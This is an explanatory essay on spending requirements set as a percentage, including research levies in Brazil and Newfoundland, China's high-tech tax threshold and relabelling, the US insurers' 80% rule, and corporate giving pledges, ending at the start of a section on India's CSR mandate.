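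The programmes' legal authority expired on 30 September 2025, while Congress was considering competing bills on repeat winners, foreign influence and commercial results. Companies kept their existing awards, but agencies stopped inviting proposals and making new awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). On 13 April 2026 President Trump signed a law that renewed both programmes until 30 September 2031. Agencies may spend money left over from fiscal year 2026 in 2027, according to Fox Rothschild's *SBIR/STTR Program Reauthorized Through 2031* (2026). Companies may therefore still receive much of the delayed money, though small companies that needed it in January may not have been able to wait.

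### Brazil's oil and electricity companies

Since 1998, Brazil's oil regulator, ANP, has included a research clause in contracts with oil producers. A company owes 1% of gross revenue for research from any field productive enough to incur the "special participation", an extra levy on the most lucrative fields. Gross revenue is a reliable base because a company can't reduce it by reporting higher costs. For a field that earns 5 billion reais, the company owes 50 million for research if the field is liable for the levy, and nothing otherwise.

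The boundary of a field matters because the levy depends on how much each field produces, so a company pays less on several small fields than on one large one. In 2014 ANP ruled that a group of fields run by Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, in the Parque das Baleias area was a single field. Petrobras contested the ruling and settled in 2019. The dispute was over the levy, which is worth far more than the research money, but the research duty depends on the same boundary.

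Under the older contracts, at least half of the money must go to universities and research institutes that ANP has accredited. The company can spend the rest in its own laboratories or with suppliers. Research projects, laboratory buildings and training can qualify, but routine technical services do not. ANP reviews each company's spending reports, and the company still owes any amount ANP rejects.

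Electricity companies have a separate duty under Law 9,991 of 2000. Companies that generate or transmit power must put at least 1% of net operating revenue toward research, with exceptions for some renewable generators. Distributors split their 1% between research and energy efficiency. Under a later amendment, 40% of the research share goes to a national science fund, 20% goes to the energy ministry, and the company spends the remaining 40% on projects it runs itself. A generator with net operating revenue of 1 billion reais therefore owes 10 million and chooses how to spend 4 million of it.

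When these projects end, the electricity regulator, ANEEL, judges whether the work was original, useful and reasonably priced. If it refuses some of the spending, the company must put the money back into its research account with interest. This is a much stronger penalty than an American agency faces for missing the 3.2% requirement. It may also push companies towards safe projects, since they learn only at the end whether their spending counts.

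The oil clause has paid for many laboratories, notably at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, where several foreign oil-service companies also opened research centres. It is harder to say how much of the research would not have happened without the clause. Petrobras began its deep-water research programme in 1986, twelve years before the first clause, and would surely have continued some of that work anyway. Assessments of the electricity programme have tended to find many projects and publications but fewer products on the market.

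The government has also redirected some of the money that electricity companies must spend on research and efficiency. A 2020 measure, which became Law 14,120 in 2021, moved uncommitted balances and up to 30% of new money into a fund that holds down electricity bills, until the end of 2025. The companies still owed the same percentage, but less of it went to research.

### Newfoundland's benchmark and the NAFTA case

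The board that regulates oil production off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada, tried to derive its percentage from the industry's actual research spending, whereas Brazil chose a round 1%. The board's 2004 guidelines required operators to spend a share of revenue on research, education and training in the province, as Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* describes. For fields in production, the board used figures from Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, to calculate the industry's research spending as a percentage of its revenue, averaged over five years. It then applied that percentage to each project's revenue.

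If Canadian oil and gas producers spent an average of 0.4% of revenue on research, a project with sales of 3 billion Canadian dollars would owe $12 million. The method is appealing because it requires a company to spend only at the average rate of its competitors. But it turns that average into a minimum, and many companies in any industry spend less than the average. The national figure also includes Alberta's oil sands, whose technical problems have little in common with those of a platform in the North Atlantic. And the amount owed still changes with revenue. If the oil price doubles, the project owes $24 million, whether or not the province has anything more to research.

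The board-approved plans for the Hibernia and Terra Nova fields already required the operators to support local research, but did not set a fixed sum. The operators challenged the guidelines in the Newfoundland courts and lost on appeal in 2008. Mobil and Murphy Oil, American companies with stakes in both fields, had meanwhile brought a claim under NAFTA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico.

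Article 1106 of NAFTA barred governments from requiring foreign investors to buy or favor local goods or services. Canada argued that research and training were not "services" in this sense. It also relied on a reservation it had made when it signed the agreement. The reservation protected the law behind the local-benefits rules, as well as later measures made under that law and consistent with it.

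In May 2012 the tribunal ruled against Canada, finding that research and training were services and that the guidelines forced the companies to buy them in the province. A majority also held that the reservation did not cover the guidelines, because they burdened the companies more than the protected law had. Philippe Sands, one of the three arbitrators, dissented on that point. *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion* (2013), published on ABLawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, calls the majority's reading "absurdly narrow". The complaint has some merit. If a reservation protects a law that lets a regulator set requirements, but does not protect any requirement stricter than the old ones, the regulator has little room to use that power.

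The tribunal rejected the companies' other argument, that Canada had treated them unfairly by changing the rules after they had invested. Canada lost because the money had to be spent in Newfoundland, not because the rules set a percentage or because the percentage was new. A duty to spend the same share on research anywhere would not have raised the same problem, but the province would have had little interest in it.

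The companies had claimed $66 million. The tribunal awarded $13.9 million to Mobil and $3.4 million to Murphy, plus interest, according to Global Affairs Canada. The companies could recover only the additional spending caused by the guidelines, so the tribunal had to estimate what they would have spent on research in the ordinary course of business. It also declined to compensate them for future spending that was still uncertain. Canada kept enforcing the guidelines, Mobil brought a second case, and the two sides settled in February 2020.

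### The genome project's ethics share

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, set aside money to study the problems it might cause. James Watson, the project's first head at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that part of the budget would go to ethics. NIH first set aside about 3% and later raised the share to 5%. The Department of Energy, which ran the other half of the American project, set aside 3%.

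In 1993 Congress made NIH's 5% for ethics research a legal minimum. The minimum does not apply in a year when the director certifies to Congress that too few ethics proposals meet the required standard. Without this exception, the institute might have had to fund poor research to reach its percentage. The exception also gives the director some discretion, because the director's own institute decides which proposals are good enough.

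The programme, known as ELSI for "ethical, legal and social implications", mostly gave grants to outside researchers. They studied who should be able to see a person's genetic results, whether insurers and employers would use them to turn people away, and how to get proper consent from DNA donors. One early group of studies compared ways of offering a test for the cystic fibrosis gene, which healthy parents can carry without knowing it. Before such tests became routine, doctors needed to know whether people understood the results.

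Because the programme received a share, its budget grew with the sequencing work. Few scholars in law or philosophy had ever had access to this much money, and a new academic field developed around it.

Critics objected that the scientists who ran the genome project also controlled the money for studying its dangers. Researchers who hoped for another grant had a reason not to conclude that the project should slow down. Finished studies also had no clear route to changing policy. A committee of the House of Representatives made this complaint in 1992 and called for an independent body to review genetic policy. The programme had an advisory working group, but its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 in a dispute over its independence, and the group was soon disbanded.

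Defenders replied that outside reviewers judged the grant proposals, that researchers were free to publish their findings, and that no other branch of science had funded so much criticism of itself. They could also point to some influence on policy. In 1995 the working group helped draft recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance, and a 2008 federal law banned such discrimination by health insurers and employers. Many others campaigned on the issue in the years between, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

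The critics' strongest point is that the ethics programme depended on the genome institute for its grants, which would still have been true with 10% of the budget. But the guaranteed 5% meant ethics research did not have to compete with sequencing for money every year, which is probably why it grew into a field at all.

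## Do spending thresholds produce more spending or relabelled spending?

Chinese companies that spend a large enough share of their sales on research can pay 15% tax on their profits instead of the usual 25%. The scheme is voluntary, unlike the American and Brazilian mandates, and a company that falls short pays the higher rate on all its profit.

From 2008, the required share was 3% for firms with sales above 200 million yuan, 4% for those with sales between 50 and 200 million, and 6% for smaller ones. Henan province's *Interpretation of High-Tech Enterprise Certification Policy* (2021) gives 5% for the smallest group and calculates the share over three years.

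Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and taxable profit of 20 million. It spends 8.4 million on research, or 2.8% of sales, so it needs to spend another 0.6 million to reach the 3% threshold. The lower tax rate would save it 2 million. The table, in millions of yuan, leaves out other tax breaks and assumes the test covers a single year.

| What the firm does | Real research | Reported research | Taxable profit | Tax | Profit after tax |
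|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.8% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Spends 0.6 more on research | 9 | 9 | 19.4 | 2.91 | 16.49 |
| Relabels 0.6 of office costs | 8.4 | 9 | 20 | 3 | 17 |

The firm gains from the extra research even if the research produces nothing. It could spend up to 2.35 million more and still gain, so the tax break should tempt firms of this kind whose research share is as low as 2.2%. But the firm gains more by relabelling, provided nobody catches it.

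When reaching a threshold brings a large reward, many firms report figures at or just above it. Economists call this bunching. Firms bunch just below thresholds that trigger a duty, such as the profit level at which Indian companies must start spending on good causes.

### Bunching in Chinese tax records

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) looked for bunching in the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Only 8% of the records showed any research spending. Among the firms that did research in 2011, small firms bunched at 6%, medium-sized firms at 4% and large firms at 3%. No group bunched at another group's threshold.

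The timing of the bunching is also hard to explain without the tax break. Before 2008 every firm faced the same 5% threshold, and firms bunched there, except for large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low tax rates. Those firms lost their low rates in 2008 and then began to bunch at 3%.

Chen and colleagues estimated what firms would have reported without the tax break. They fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold, then extended it across the range where firms might have changed their behaviour. Compared with that estimate, reported research in 2011 was about 25% higher among large firms in the affected range, 17% higher among medium-sized firms and 10% higher among small ones.

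These averages include many firms that did nothing. About half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it. Besides reaching 3%, a firm had to pass an audit, earn 60% of its sales from high-tech products and have a workforce made up of at least 30% graduates.

### How much was relabelled

Bunching shows that firms changed the numbers they reported, but not whether they did more research. To find out, Chen and colleagues relied on the fact that Chinese accounting places research under administrative expenses, alongside managers' pay, business travel and office equipment. If a firm relabels travel as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount, whereas a firm that hires more scientists has no obvious reason to spend less on travel.

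Those other expenses fell abruptly at each threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the 3% threshold they had to meet. It was 1.3% for medium-sized firms and 1.4% for small ones. When Chen and colleagues tested each group at the other groups' thresholds, they found no drop.

Firms could also have reached the threshold by understating their sales, which would raise research spending as a share of sales. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. The tax authority holds invoices from a firm's trading partners, so a false sales figure is easier to detect than a business trip recorded as research spending.

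The drop in office costs has other possible explanations. The tax break may have prompted accountants to identify research they had previously recorded as general administration. Some firms may also have cut office costs to pay for real research. The firms that sought the tax break may already have differed from the others.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a model of large firms, which do more than 80% of the research. Each simulated firm weighs the benefits of research against its cost, the expense of certification and the risk of punishment for relabelling. The researchers adjusted the model until the simulated firms bunched and cut their office costs about as much as real firms did. The model implies that firms using the tax break had relabelled an average of 24.2% of their reported research. The figure ranges from 4% at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth, and firms with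 poor research opportunities relabelled the most.

The 24.2% is a share of all the research spending these firms reported, so relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase. The median firm in the model raised its real research spending by 16.4%. If a firm with that increase and average relabelling reports 100 yuan of research spending, about 76 yuan is real, and it would have spent 65 without the tax break. Its reported spending has therefore risen by 35 yuan, of which 24 is relabelled and 11 is real. This rough calculation combines an average with a median, but it suggests that relabelling accounts for more than two thirds of such a firm's reported increase.

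Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's real research raises its productivity, meaning its output from the same inputs, by 9%. The tax break raised productivity by about 0.8% on average among large firms in the affected range.

The estimate of relabelling is less certain than the bunching. It depends on the model's assumptions about what relabelling costs a firm, although several alternative versions gave similar answers. It also covers only costs moved from within administrative expenses. Chen and colleagues found no shifts from other accounts, but their method looks for sudden changes at the threshold, so it could miss a firm that overstates its research spending by the same amount every year, and it can't distinguish good research from bad.

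### Later evidence from China

Qiu and Tao's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of High-Tech Enterprise Qualification Certification* used patents to measure what certified firms produced. It found that certification raised real innovation overall, mostly among established firms, those certified early and those certified more than once. Firms certified only once showed no gain, and new entrants did worse than they would have without certification. This fits the simulations by Chen and colleagues, in which a more generous tax break or a lower threshold attracts less productive firms that relabel more.

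Firms still bunch markedly near the thresholds, and some manipulate their earnings before they apply, according to researchers at Beijing's tax bureau cited in Chen Yikan's *Beijing Tax Officials Suggest Better Standards for High-Tech Firms* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The researchers warn that rigid tests of research spending lead firms to race to hit the target.

The government has become stricter. Chen Yikan (2026), in *More Than 6,600 Firms Lose High-Tech Status*, counted at least 6,649 firms that had lost their certification since 2025, or about 1.3% of the more than 500,000 that held it in 2024. Tian Binbin, a tax scholar quoted in the article, says that such firms have typically falsified their figures, for example by recording production costs and office expenses as research. But the count is a poor measure of relabelling, because the official notices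 give no reasons and firms can also lose their status over staffing, product sales or environmental penalties. In one case, two coal-mining subsidiaries of Dayou Energy have to pay about 336 million yuan in back taxes and late fees for 2022 to 2024, according to Chen Yikan's *Tighter Supervision of High-Tech Tax Breaks* (2026).

A firm that loses its status usually repays the tax it saved, plus a late fee of 0.05% a day. If the firm in the first example relabelled its office costs and had to repay a year later, it would owe the 2 million yuan plus a fee of about 365,000. With no other penalty, relabelling would be worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught exceeded about 85%. Fines and the loss of local grants would lower that figure, but repayment with interest alone is a weak deterrent.

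Some firms fail the test only because their sales grew too fast for their research spending to keep up, and Ge Yuyu of the Shanghai National Accounting Institute wants leniency for them. If the example firm's research spending reached 9 million yuan but its sales rose unexpectedly to 320 million, its share would be 2.8% again.

### American insurers and the 80% rule

American health insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care in plans sold to individuals and small employers, and at least 85% in plans sold to large employers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set these minimums, and since 2011 insurers that spend too little have had to refund the difference to their customers. They refunded about $1.1 billion for 2011.

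Congress wanted lower premiums, but the rule limits an insurer's margin to a percentage of premiums, so higher premiums allow a larger margin in dollars. The following table shows an insurer with an 80% minimum (figures in $ million).

| Situation | Premiums | Medical claims | Refund | Left for running costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are low | 100 | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Claims rise | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
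| Claims and premiums both rise | 110 | 88 | 0 | 22 |

The first insurer has little reason to resist an extra $5 million in hospital bills, since it would otherwise refund the money. If it spends $1 million on staff who bargain with hospitals, its customers receive the savings, so it can increase its profit by dismissing the staff. If customers will pay higher premiums, higher claims also let it keep more money.

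Economists have known about this problem since the 1960s from studying electricity companies, whose regulators let them earn a return on their costs. Steve Cicala, an economist who has studied both electricity and health insurance, told the American Economic Association that electricity regulators at least check whether costs are legitimate, a check that health insurers did not face.

In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) tested the effect using insurers' annual accounts from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers whose average share was below the minimum before the rule with those that already met it. Among sellers of individual policies, the share spent on care rose 7.3 percentage points more in the first group than in the second, nearly closing an average gap of about 8 points.

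The insurers closed the gap mainly by paying out more. Relative to the other insurers and to earlier trends, their claims per customer rose by about 7% on average over three years, and by about 11% in the third year. For policies bought through employers, the estimated increase was 2%, which is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Cicala and colleagues conclude that the rule did not affect premiums, which is slightly too strong. When their analysis accounts for how far each insurer was below the minimum, an insurer 10 points short cut its premiums by about 4.5% in the first year. By the third year the estimated cut was 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average cut over all three years was about 3%, which was statistically significant, while claims rose by more, about 7%. Customers therefore seem to have got some of the saving Congress intended, but it may not have lasted.

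The agency that runs the rule reports much larger savings. It applies insurers' old spending shares to their current claims to calculate what premiums would have been. This assumes claims would have been just as high without the rule, which Cicala and colleagues dispute.

### Did insurers relabel too?

Insurers can count some programmes to improve the quality of care, such as efforts to reduce medical errors, towards the 80%. An insurer might relabel ordinary office work as one of these programmes. Cicala and colleagues found little scope for this, because quality programmes cost only about 1% of premiums. Their main measure of claims also excluded these programmes, so such relabelling can't explain the 7% rise.

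They also found signs that insurers cut administrative costs, which would be consistent with less bargaining with hospitals. This evidence is weaker because the detailed figures began only in 2010. They could not tell whether the higher claims bought customers more generous cover or just paid doctors and hospitals higher prices. Sicker customers are unlikely to explain the increase, because even if enrolment had grown by 20%, the new customers would have had to be 42% more expensive than the old ones.

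Insurers can also inflate the figures in their accounts by overestimating the claims they have yet to pay. In *Accounting-Based Regulation*, Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2021) found that insurers consistently did this when an accurate estimate would have triggered refunds. They estimated that about 14% of insurers did so deliberately, and that customers missed out on hundreds of millions of dollars in refunds.

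This weakens the case that all of the extra spending was real. The insurers below the minimum covered about 2.7 million people with individual policies in 2010, at roughly $1,600 each in claims, so a 7% rise comes to about $300 million a year. Cicala and colleagues measured claims as insurers recorded them, so some of that rise may have been overestimates that insurers never paid out. Overestimates probably don't account for most of the rise, because an insurer that overestimates one year's claims has to overestimate again the next year to keep its recorded claims high.

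The minimum may also have led some insurers to lower their shares. *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) found that insurers above the minimum lowered their shares towards it, much as British officials treated the 0.7% aid target as a ceiling. If so, Cicala and colleagues overstated the total increase, because they measured low spenders against these insurers. But in their data, the shares of insurers above the minimum changed little, so the question remains open.

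### When the money is real

A threshold is more likely to produce real spending when the money has to be paid to someone outside the organisation. A hospital has its own record of what an insurer paid it, while a Chinese firm can relabel a manager's salary as research without involving anyone else. But paying an outsider doesn't guarantee that the money is well spent. Insurers below the minimum would otherwise have had to refund the money, so they had little reason to care what it bought.

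Relabelling is also easier to limit when auditors have few firms to check. Chen and colleagues compared China's threshold with an American-style tax credit, which subsidises each extra yuan of research. For each policy, they calculated the ratio of tax lost to real research gained. The ratio was 2.5 for the threshold. For the credit, it was 0.15 if firms reported honestly, but 4.13 if they relabelled as much as they did under the threshold. The credit was the better policy only if relabelling stayed below about 14% of reported research. Chen and colleagues expect more relabelling under a credit, because every firm doing research could claim it and auditors would have more firms to check.

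A larger reward makes relabelling worse. In the simulations, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% with a 6% threshold increased the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. A demanding threshold with a modest reward, requiring large firms to spend 6% and taxing them at 17%, produced about as much extra research as the actual scheme and lost less tax revenue, because it attracted firms with better projects.

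The Beijing tax researchers want officials to consider how fast a firm's research share is growing, along with the quality of its patents and its sales of new products. A growth test would give firms already past the threshold a reason to do more research. But a firm could also pass the test by relabelling a little more of its other spending as research each year.

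## What do companies owe when they pledge a share of sales or profit?

India requires larger firms to spend money on charity, but most companies elsewhere can choose whether to pledge and whether to base the pledge on sales or profit. For a company with sales of $100 million and a pre-tax profit of $4 million, a 1% pledge would be $1 million if based on sales and $40,000 if based on pre-tax profit.

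| Pledge | Amount owed | Part of the year's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of sales | $1,000,000 | 25% |
| 5% of profit | $200,000 | 5% |
| 2% of profit | $80,000 | 2% |
| 1% of profit | $40,000 | 1% |

Two companies of this kind could both advertise "1%" while the one pledging sales gives 25 times as much as the one pledging profit, because their profit margin is 4%. For a software company that keeps 20% of its sales as profit, 1% of sales equals 5% of profit. In a year when the example company only breaks even, it owes nothing under a profit pledge but still owes $1 million under the sales pledge, which it must pay from savings or loans.

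American companies gave 0.9% of their pre-tax profit to charity in 2022, according to figures in the Star Tribune from Giving USA, an annual report on American philanthropy. Giving USA's estimate for 2024 was about 1.1%, or $44.4 billion. At those rates the example company would give between $36,000 and $44,000, so a pledge of 1% of profit would commit it to roughly the average rate. Large, profitable companies dominate that average, though, and a company that had given nothing before would still be giving more.

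### 1% for the Planet

1% for the Planet, a Vermont non-profit, certifies companies that give 1% of sales to environmental causes. Its members, which include the clothing company Patagonia, had given $846 million by the end of 2025, according to the non-profit's *Annual Reports*.

A member starts from its total revenue and subtracts returns, discounts and pass-through costs, such as money an advertising agency spends for a client and then gets back. If the example company's $100 million included $8 million of returns and discounts, it would owe $920,000.

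A company can also join with a single brand or product. If the example company registers only a product with $5 million of sales, it owes $50,000, or 0.05% of its total sales. It may put the logo only on that product. A shopper could still easily assume that the whole company gives 1%. The newer logos reduce this risk by distinguishing a "certified business" from a "certified product".

The money has to go to organisations that 1% for the Planet has vetted. A charity that spends at least half its programme budget on approved environmental work can receive money for any purpose, but other charities can receive it only for approved programmes. Members may also spend up to half their 1% with approved businesses that have a legally protected public purpose, if no law requires the purchase and the member gets no direct operational or financial benefit from it.

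Donations that customers make at the till do not count, nor do employees' payroll gifts, fines or, in most cases, grants from a company's separate foundation. These exclusions prevent several easy kinds of relabelling, but members can count sponsorships, event tickets and products they buy from a partner charity, as well as fees they pay to B Lab, which certifies companies' social and environmental performance. A company that would have bought these things anyway can count them without giving anything new.

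Every year, members send in proof of their revenue and receipts for their gifts. Proof of revenue can be an accountant's letter, the first page of a tax return or a report exported from bookkeeping software. The export is the weakest proof because the company keeps those books itself. If the example company gives less than $950,000, it loses its membership and the logo. If it gives $960,000, it still fails certification, but the rules don't call for expulsion.

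Members' deadline is 120 days after the end of their financial year. They can ask for five more months, during which new gifts may count towards the old year. With that extension, a company that has given too little by the end of December has until about the end of September to give the rest.

Customers can look up whether a company is a member of 1% for the Planet, but not what it sold or gave, because the organization's *FAQs* promise members confidentiality about their finances. The organization also charges dues that rise with revenue, so it loses income when it expels a member.

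An EU directive that took effect on 27 September 2026 addresses this conflict of interest by requiring an independent body to monitor any scheme behind a sustainability label. 1% for the Planet has appointed BSI, a British certification company, according to its *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive (ECGT or EMPCO)*. The outside audit is optional for members, so a company that sells only in America can skip it.

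### Pledges without an audit

Pledge 1%, another American non-profit, lets companies promise equity, staff time, products or profit, in any combination. Its *How it works* says that companies need not give exactly 1%, and that nobody will audit them or require a report. If the example company pledges 1% of profit and gives $10,000 instead of $40,000, it faces no penalty.

This makes the pledge easy to take. Pledge 1% (2026) counts almost 20,000 companies, more than four times as many as 1% for the Planet, but it is much harder to say how many keep their pledge. In a member survey by Pledge 1% (2024), 82% of respondents said they were actively working to fulfil their pledges. The survey reached more than 8,000 members, but only 226 companies, less than 3%, answered. Companies that ignore their pledge are also likely to ignore a survey about it, and a company can work towards a pledge for years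 without meeting it.

Minnesota has an older scheme that relies on reputation. Twenty-three companies formed the 5 Percent Club in 1976 and publicly pledged 5% of their pre-tax earnings, according to Twin Cities Business' *Corporate Philanthropy*. The Minneapolis Regional Chamber, a business association, now runs the club as the Minnesota Keystone Program and also admits companies that give 2%.

Minneapolis Regional Chamber's *Minnesota Keystone Enrollment* bases the pledge on domestic pre-tax profit. If half of the example company's profit comes from abroad, it needs to give only $40,000 for the 2% level or $100,000 for the 5% level. Companies with uneven profits may use a three-year average, and banks, insurers and utilities may use their industries' usual accounting methods.

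Each company works out its own percentage on a worksheet. The chamber publishes the names of those that qualify and honours them at an annual lunch. The enrolment instructions don't ask for receipts or mention a penalty, so a company that falls short just doesn't qualify. The chamber lists a company at the 2% level even if it gives 4.9%. Once the example company has given $80,000, it gains no further recognition until it reaches $200,000. The same kind of incentive made Chinese firms bunch at their research thresholds. The Star Tribune reports that about 100 Keystone companies give 5% or more.

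### Jackets, licences and hours

1% for the Planet used to require members to give at least half of their 1% in cash, which meant $500,000 for the example company. Members can now meet the whole commitment, apart from their dues, with products, professional services or volunteering. The rules on advertising, however, have become stricter. A member could once count spending on approved advertisements that featured 1% for the Planet, but it must now produce the material with a partner organisation and focus on that partner's mission.

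Donated products count at the price a customer would pay. If the example company makes a jacket for $80 and sells it for $200, it can meet its $1 million commitment with 5,000 jackets that cost it $400,000. The cost is even lower if the jackets would otherwise have gone unsold. A software company could meet the same commitment by giving away 1,000 licences priced at $1,000 each and spend almost nothing.

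The recipient must accept the gift and confirm it in writing, which should stop a company from dumping useless goods on a charity. But a charity has little reason to dispute the price of something it gets for free, even if it would never have paid that much.

Staff time raises the same problem. Keystone counts volunteering on company time at its actual cost or at $26.87 an hour. At that rate, the example company could reach the 2% level with about 2,980 hours, which is one paid day per employee if it has 400 employees.

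1% for the Planet's earlier rules valued a volunteer's hour at $29.95, unless the company chose to use its own average wage. Professional work counted at the normal billing rate, as it still does. A lawyer who charged $500 an hour could earn the firm almost 17 times as much credit by giving legal advice as by planting trees. The higher credit may be fair if the charity needs legal advice.

### Equity before it has a price

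A new company often has no profit to give, so Pledge 1% suggests that it reserve 1% of its shares for charity. Usually nobody knows what those shares are worth until the company is acquired or goes public. Pledge 1% tells founders that reserving the shares takes a board resolution and "thirty minutes", and that no shares change hands until the acquisition or listing. Founders can change the beneficiary in the meantime, and the charity gets nothing if the company fails.

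A board resolution is also a weak promise. Pledge 1%'s *What is an equity pledge?* warns that a resolution does not legally bind the company and that a change of leadership can put the gift at risk. A warrant is stronger because it is a contract giving a charity or charitable fund the right to buy the shares at a nominal price.

Even a binding pledge can shrink when a company issues new shares. Suppose the example company has 10 million shares and reserves 100,000 of them for charity. If it later issues another 10 million to investors, the reserved shares fall from 1% of the total to 0.5%. If a buyer then pays $60 million for the company, the charity receives $300,000 instead of $600,000. A "topping off" clause avoids this by requiring the company to reserve more shares before the sale. The full $600,000 would equal fifteen years of giving 1% of profit, although the company would pay it only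 once.

Some companies spread the gift over several years. Twilio and Okta, two American software companies, used a model in which the company typically issues 0.1% of its shares each year for ten years. Later instalments are worth more if the share price rises, but the board usually has to vote on each one, and a new owner may not want to continue.

### Target's 5%

In 1946 Nelson Dayton committed his family's Minneapolis department store, which later became the retailer Target, to give 5% of its income to the community each year. At the time, companies could deduct gifts of up to 5% of their taxable income. They could legally give more, although Target's *50 Years of Giving* (2012) describes 5% as "the maximum allowed by law". Congress raised the deduction limit to 10% in 1981, and Target stayed at 5%.

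Target's *People* now defines the base as the average of the previous three years' pre-tax profits. The company counts donated products, cash and its foundation's grants, but not the cash it pays into the foundation, which would otherwise count twice. The table combines donations from Target's *2024 Sustainability and Governance Report* (2024) with profits from its *2025 Annual Report* and earlier accounts.

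| Year | Donations | Share of that year's profit | Share of the previous three years' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $274 million | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 2022 | $328 million | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 2023 | $333 million | 6.3% | 5.6% |

Target met its own test in all three years. Averaging made its giving steadier without reducing it. Its 2021 donations look small only because profit was unusually high that year, and it gave 5.3% of its profit over the three years combined.

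Anyone can check the base against Target's audited accounts, but the donations are harder to check. Target's definition does not specify whether a donated product counts at its shelf price or at what Target paid for it, and the choice could decide whether the company reaches 5%. In 2023 it needed to give $298 million. Suppose half of its $333 million in donations consisted of products counted at shelf price. Target's goods cost it about 72.5 cents per dollar of sales that year, so valuing those products at cost would lower the total to $287 million, slightly less than 5%.

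### Google's 1%

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made a vaguer promise when the company listed on the stock market in 2004. In a letter to investors, they wrote that they intended to contribute employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to a new foundation. They set no deadline and did not define profit.

Google started generously in 2005, when it gave its foundation $90 million, about 6% of that year's net profit, and recorded the gift as a separate expense. It also set aside the value of 3 million shares, then about 1% of the company, for philanthropy over up to twenty years. Much of this work went through Google.org, which Google set up as part of the company so that it could invest in start-ups and pay engineers as well as make grants. This structure made it harder to tell which spending counted towards the 1%.

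In 2017 Google promised $1 billion in grants over five years. Alphabet, its parent company, earned about $241 billion after tax from 2018 to 2022. The promised grants would come to about 0.4% of that, and 1% would be $2.4 billion. Google also gives charities free search advertising and staff time, which could easily make up the difference if counted at market prices. But Alphabet no longer reports charitable giving as a separate expense, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for Google as for Target.

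The equity promise is even harder to assess, because its size depends on when Google valued the shares. In late 2005, 3 million shares were worth roughly $900 million. After two stock splits, a foundation that had received and kept them would now own 120 million shares, worth $24 billion at $200 each.

### A share of every sale

Shoppers usually see these pledges on a label. If the example company sells a shirt for $50, 1% of sales is 50 cents, 5% of profit is 10 cents and 1% of profit is 2 cents. "A portion of the proceeds" could mean any of these. Some companies also cap the total donation. If the example company promised 1% of each sale up to $500,000, it would reach the cap halfway through its $100 million of sales, and later purchases would not increase the donation. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, an American charity watchdog, asks companies to disclose the expected amount per purchase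 and any cap.

The new EU directive goes further for environmental claims. 1% for the Planet advises members to write that a product "supports our commitment to contribute 1% of annual sales" and not to call it "eco-friendly", because the certification covers a company's giving, not the environmental effects of its products. A member that has not completed its first certification should say only that it has committed to give. The directive also covers products already on the shelves, so companies may have to put stickers over old claims, but it does not apply to sales between businesses.

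### The American tax floor

Under a law passed in 2025, American corporations can deduct only the part of their charitable gifts that exceeds 1% of taxable income. This floor applies to tax years that begin after 31 December 2025, and the existing ceiling of 10% of taxable income remains. If the example company's taxable income is also $4 million, it can't deduct the first $40,000 it gives in a year, or anything above $400,000. The table uses the 21% federal tax rate.

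| Pledge | Gift | Deductible before | Deductible now | Tax saved now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of profit | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% of profit | $200,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 | $33,600 |
| 1% of sales | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $360,000 | $75,600 |

The floor costs the company $8,400 in each case, which is 21% of the smallest gift and less than 1% of the largest. A company that gives more than the ceiling can carry the excess forward for up to five years. This doesn't help a company that gives $1 million every year on the same profit, because each new gift already reaches the ceiling.

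A company that gives 1% of its profit can recover some of the deduction by paying two years' gifts at once. If it gives $80,000 in one year and nothing in the next, it can deduct $40,000. It could also pay the $80,000 into a donor-advised fund, an account from which it recommends grants later. Charities would then still receive money every year.

The company can instead sponsor a charity's event. If it reasonably expects publicity worth what it pays, it can usually deduct the payment as a business expense, which the floor does not affect. This gives companies a reason to relabel gifts as marketing, the reverse of the usual temptation. 1% for the Planet does not base its rules on tax deductibility, so a member could deduct a sponsorship as marketing and still count it towards its 1%.

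Companies are already giving more thought to the timing of their gifts because of the floor, according to Tonello's *2026 Outlook for Corporate Citizenship and Philanthropy*, which draws on a survey of 70 people who run corporate giving programmes. Of those surveyed, 52% expected to put more resources into volunteering, while a significant minority expected to cut cash grants. The tax change may not be the main cause, but it favours volunteering. A company can deduct employees' wages for time spent volunteering just as it can for their usual work, so $40,000 of paid volunteering still saves the example company $8,400 in tax, while $40,000 in cash gifts saves it nothing.

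## What happened when India made 2% of profit compulsory?

Since April 2014, India has required its larger companies to spend a share of their profit on good causes. The requirement is in Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013, which calls this spending corporate social responsibility, or CSR. The requirement applies to any company that had, in the previous financial year, a net profit of at least 5 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), sales of at least 1,000 crore or a net worth of at least 500 crore. The profit test is usually the one that matters, because 5 crore is close to the median firm's profit, according to *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016).

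### How much a company owes

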